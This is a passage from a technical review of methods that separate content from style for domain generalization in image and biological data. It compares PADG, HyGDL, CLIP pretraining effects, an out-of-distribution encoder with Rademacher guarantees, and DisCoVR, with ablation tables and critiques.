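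5. For a new image, the method adds a second prediction to the first. This one compares the image's domain code with the average codes of each class in each source domain.

Part 3 hides the domain with a loss that is lowest when all source domains have equal probabilities. With three domains, the loss is 1.10 when each has a probability of one third, and 2.03 when the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The last part brings domain information back, on the reasoning that a sketch may look more like some source domains than others. PADG therefore separates the two kinds of information but keeps both.

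PADG averaged 78.7% on the five collections. Ordinary training from the same CLIP model reached 72.2%, and the best earlier method reached 78.1%. The spread over three runs was between 0.1 and 0.4 points on each collection, so the lead over ordinary training is well beyond chance. The ablation shows where it came from:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned text prompts only | 73.4% |
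| With the language model's descriptions | 74.9% |
| With separate image prompts, no descriptions | 76.7% |
| With both | 77.5% |
| With altered styles as well | 78.3% |
| With predictions from the domain code as well | 78.7% |

Adding the trainable image prompts contributed the most, but the same step also adds the loss that hides the domain, so the ablation doesn't show how much each contributed. MaPLe, an earlier method that trains prompts for both networks without separating domains, averaged 74.4%. The extra prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the two methods differ in other ways.

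A cleaner test compares different kinds of text on VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet. The average score was 74.7% without descriptions and 75.6% with a simple handwritten phrase for each class. It rose to 76.4% with detailed descriptions from the language model and to 76.6% with summaries of what the domains had in common. Separating the invariant part added 0.24 points of the total 1.87-point gain. The separation made no difference when the language model gave only one answer to each question instead of nine.

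Cheng and colleagues chose the loss weights from results on Office-Home and TerraIncognita and used them on all five datasets. If those results came from the test domains, the final accuracies on these two datasets are somewhat inflated.

### Separating style during pretraining

In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) separate content from style while the encoder is learning from unlabelled images. They build on the masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of each image and learns to fill in the missing parts. The model may learn to rely on texture, since texture helps to fill the gaps.

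Fu and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder on ordinary images and tested its features on restyled copies with the same content. After 1,600 passes through the data, a linear classifier scored 70.3% on ordinary images and 12.6% on restyled ones, so the features depended heavily on style. The score on restyled images had peaked at 13.2% after 1,000 passes. They conclude that longer training makes the model unlearn robust features, but a fall of 0.6 percentage points is weak evidence for this.

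Their own method, HyGDL, trains on pairs made of an image and a restyled copy:

1. Give the image the style of a randomly chosen picture, using the same normalisation as in MUNIT.
2. Encode the copy with the network in training, called the student. Encode the original with a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. Penalise any difference in direction between the two codes.
3. Average the two codes to find the content direction. The part of a code along this direction is the content, and the remainder is the style.
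4. Hide most of the original image and encode the rest. From this code, a decoder has to fill in the original when given the original's style, and the copy when given the copy's style.

For example, suppose the two codes are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average points along (1, 1), and projecting either code onto that direction gives the same content part, (0.7, 0.7). The remainders, (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), are the style parts. They are orthogonal to the content part by construction, but orthogonality doesn't guarantee independence, a limitation shared by the difference loss in Domain Separation Networks. In the main experiments, the content part has two dimensions, which the method finds from a whole batch of images.

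After pretraining, Fu and colleagues keep only the student and train it further on labelled images. Nothing then restricts the classifier to the content part, so the split can help only by changing what the encoder learned.

The table shows average percentage accuracy on unseen domains. For DomainNet, "to diagrams" means training on paintings, photographs and sketches and testing on clip art, infographics and quick drawings. "From diagrams" is the reverse.

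| Method | PACS | DomainNet, to diagrams | DomainNet, from diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| SimCLR V2 (contrastive) | 50.1 | 23.1 | 28.6 |
| Masked autoencoder with restyled images | 52.7 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| HyGDL | 58.1 | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| CycleMAE, with ImageNet pretraining | 71.4 | 47.2 | 58.8 |

HyGDL did better than the masked autoencoder with restyled images in all three tests, by 4.3 to 6.6 points, but it did worse than the contrastive method in the last one. Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the quick drawings, which are so sparse that the encoder learns little from filling in their missing parts.

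The ablations support training on restyled pairs more than they support splitting content from style. On PACS, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 51.8% without the penalty that matches the codes of an image and its restyled copy, and to 56.3% when the decoder no longer had to reconstruct the copy. No version kept both losses and removed only the split. The paper doesn't report the spread across seeds. Two rows of the ablation table, one for a contrastive loss and one for a different decoder layer, have identical accuracies in all four domains, which suggests a copying error.

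The source of the styles mattered more than most parts of the method. With a one-dimensional content part, HyGDL averaged 56.9% on PACS when the styles came from paintings, but only 50.4% when they came from photographs or cartoons. This 6.5-point difference is larger than HyGDL's lead over the restyled autoencoder on PACS. Paintings are also one of the four test domains, so in that test the styles were not really unseen. This overlap cannot be the main reason for the gain, because switching from photograph styles to painting styles raised accuracy more on photographs (13.7 points) than on paintings (8.1 points). A more likely reason is that paintings have more varied styles.

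### What the encoder has already seen

Pretraining, rather than separating content from style, may explain much of the progress on unseen domains. The table compares PACS results from Fu and colleagues (first row) and Cheng and colleagues (other rows). None of the models in the table separates content from style.

| Starting point | Training on PACS | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | Ordinary | 30.3% |
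| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | Ordinary | 85.5% |
| CLIP | Ordinary | 93.7% |
| CLIP | None | 96.2% |

The networks also differ in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole increase. But the gap between the first two rows is 55 points, about ten times HyGDL's lead over its closest rival without ImageNet pretraining. CLIP did better with no training on PACS than after ordinary training on three of its domains. PADG's 97.8% is only 1.6 points above CLIP's score with no PACS training.

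The same problem affects tests that train on a single domain. With one PACS domain for training and three for testing, the part of PADG that uses language averaged 90.4%, compared with 74.9% for UDIM, the best listed method without CLIP. But CLIP alone reached 88.7%, so it accounts for 13.8 points of the 15.5-point lead.

PADG had much more room to improve on CLIP with TerraIncognita's wildlife photographs than with PACS. CLIP alone averaged 33.4% on TerraIncognita, ordinary training raised this to 52.3%, and PADG reached 59.3%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that CLIP scored poorly because its text network gives similar codes to rare and common animals, such as bobcats and cats.

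CLIP learned from web images, which include many sketches and paintings, so the held-out PACS domain may not be unseen for CLIP. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by training CLIP models on different parts of LAION, a large public collection of web images. One part contained only natural images, without renditions such as paintings and drawings. In a random sample of 57 million LAION images, an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions, and many more were ambiguous.

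The study measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds the level expected from its accuracy on ordinary images. The model trained only on natural images was as robust as one trained on 200 million mixed images when tested on natural images, but much less robust on renditions such as drawings and paintings. CLIP's strong results on renditions thus depend largely on having trained on such images.

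*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled the training data more closely, by choosing which domains and which classes within them CLIP would learn from. With the test domain left out entirely, accuracy on the test classes was as follows, with the spread over three trainings:

| Test domain | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 33.8 ± 0.5% |
| Sketches | 30.1 ± 1.4% |
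| Clip art | 27.4 ± 1.2% |
| Infographics | 13.6 ± 0.6% |
| Quick drawings | 4.8 ± 1.1% |

Training on more varied domains helped substantially, and clip art was the most useful addition for recognising sketches. But the models still did worse than one trained on similar images of the test classes. Surprisingly, CLIP did better when it had seen nothing from the test domain than when it had seen only some of that domain's classes. Perhaps a model that sees sketches of only some classes learns to associate the sketch style with those classes, much as with held-out combinations of digit and colour.

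These results make high scores from methods that use CLIP hard to interpret. A fair test of whether separation helps on unseen sketches would need an encoder that had never trained on sketches, and a comparison of the method with and without the split. HyGDL comes closer because it doesn't use a large pretrained encoder, but its ablations don't isolate the split's effect.

### Guarantees for the training distribution

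A theorem about unseen domains would reduce the need for such tests. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) proves results about an encoder for unfamiliar images, but they do not cover accuracy on a new domain. The encoder is meant to warn a self-driving car that an image is unlike the training data and to identify whether the rain or the background is the reason, not to classify objects.

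The system uses certain code entries for rain and others for background. If an image's rain entries lie far from the clusters found in training, the system reports unfamiliar rain. Cars often have little spare computing power, so Rahiminasab and colleagues train a small student encoder to imitate a larger teacher. Two constraints keep the factors apart. When only the rain changes between two images, the student's rain entries must preserve the teacher's information about the change, and the gap in information between these entries and the others must stay the same. Training increases the weight of each constraint until the student satisfies it within a chosen margin.

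The guarantee limits how much worse the student's losses can be on new images than on the training images. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a type of model can fit random labels. A model that can fit anything may have memorised its training data, so a low training loss is weaker evidence that it will do well on new images. The limit on this complexity is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images, so four times as many images would halve it. But the guarantee only covers new images from the same distribution as the training images, so it doesn't apply to snowy scenes if the training images contain no snow.

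The test used images from a driving simulator, with 3,000 for training. The score was the chance that the detector ranked a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The teacher scored 97% for rain and 88% for background. A student with half of the neurons removed scored about 86% and 80%, but needed 4.4 megabytes instead of 12.4 and ran more than twice as fast. Comparing the student with its teacher shows how much compression lowers the score. Showing that the constraints helped would require a comparison with a student of the same size trained without them.

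Rahiminasab and colleagues chose not to compare their encoder with methods for unseen domains, because those methods solve a different problem. The encoder's results are useful for detecting a shift, but they are not evidence that separation helps a classifier cope with one.

### Experimental conditions absent from training

In biology, the domains are often experimental conditions, such as different drugs, and the content is whatever the conditions share. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, present DisCoVR, a variational autoencoder for such data. It encodes each measurement x as a shared code z and a condition code w, and assumes that

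p(x, y, z, w) = p(y) p(w | y) p(z) p(x | z, w)

where y is the condition. The shared code has the same distribution under every condition, so this is the usual model of content and style with a label for the style.

The model reconstructs each measurement twice, once from the shared code z alone and once from z and the condition code w together. The first reconstruction keeps z from losing all its information, and adversarial training penalises this reconstruction for revealing the condition. Under the model, the condition codes centre on the average shared code for that condition, which also encourages the encoder to keep z informative.

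In a simple test, x was the sum of two independent standard normal variables, z and w, and the label recorded whether w was positive. The correct distribution of z given x alone has mean x/2 and variance 1/2. DisCoVR's divergence from the correct distribution was 0.17, compared with 1.77 for the next best method.

Another test used two copies of each MNIST digit, one without red and the other without green. A good shared code should produce the same mixed colour for both copies. With correct labels, the best earlier methods did as well as DisCoVR. When 30% of the labels were wrong, DisCoVR's error was 0.087 and the next-best method's was 0.099.

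The scientific data came from 13,999 blood cells of eight patients with lupus. Some of the cells had been treated with interferon beta, a protein that activates immune genes. In the shared code, cells grouped by type whether or not they had been treated, while the condition code captured the treatment's effect. Reconstructions from the shared code alone lacked the extra variation in the genes that interferon activates. A biologist could compare them with reconstructions that also use the condition code to find out which genes the treatment affects.

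Slavutsky and colleagues give new treatments, patients and species as reasons for separating the codes, but their main tests use only conditions that were present in training. The tests therefore show how well DisCoVR separates known conditions, not how it handles new ones. The shared encoder needs only the measurement, so it could process a cell that had received a new drug, but nothing guarantees that it would place the cell with others of its type. The condition encoder also needs a label from the training list, which a new drug wouldn't have. Leaving out one patient at a time would be an easy first test, although a new patient is probably a smaller change than a new drug.
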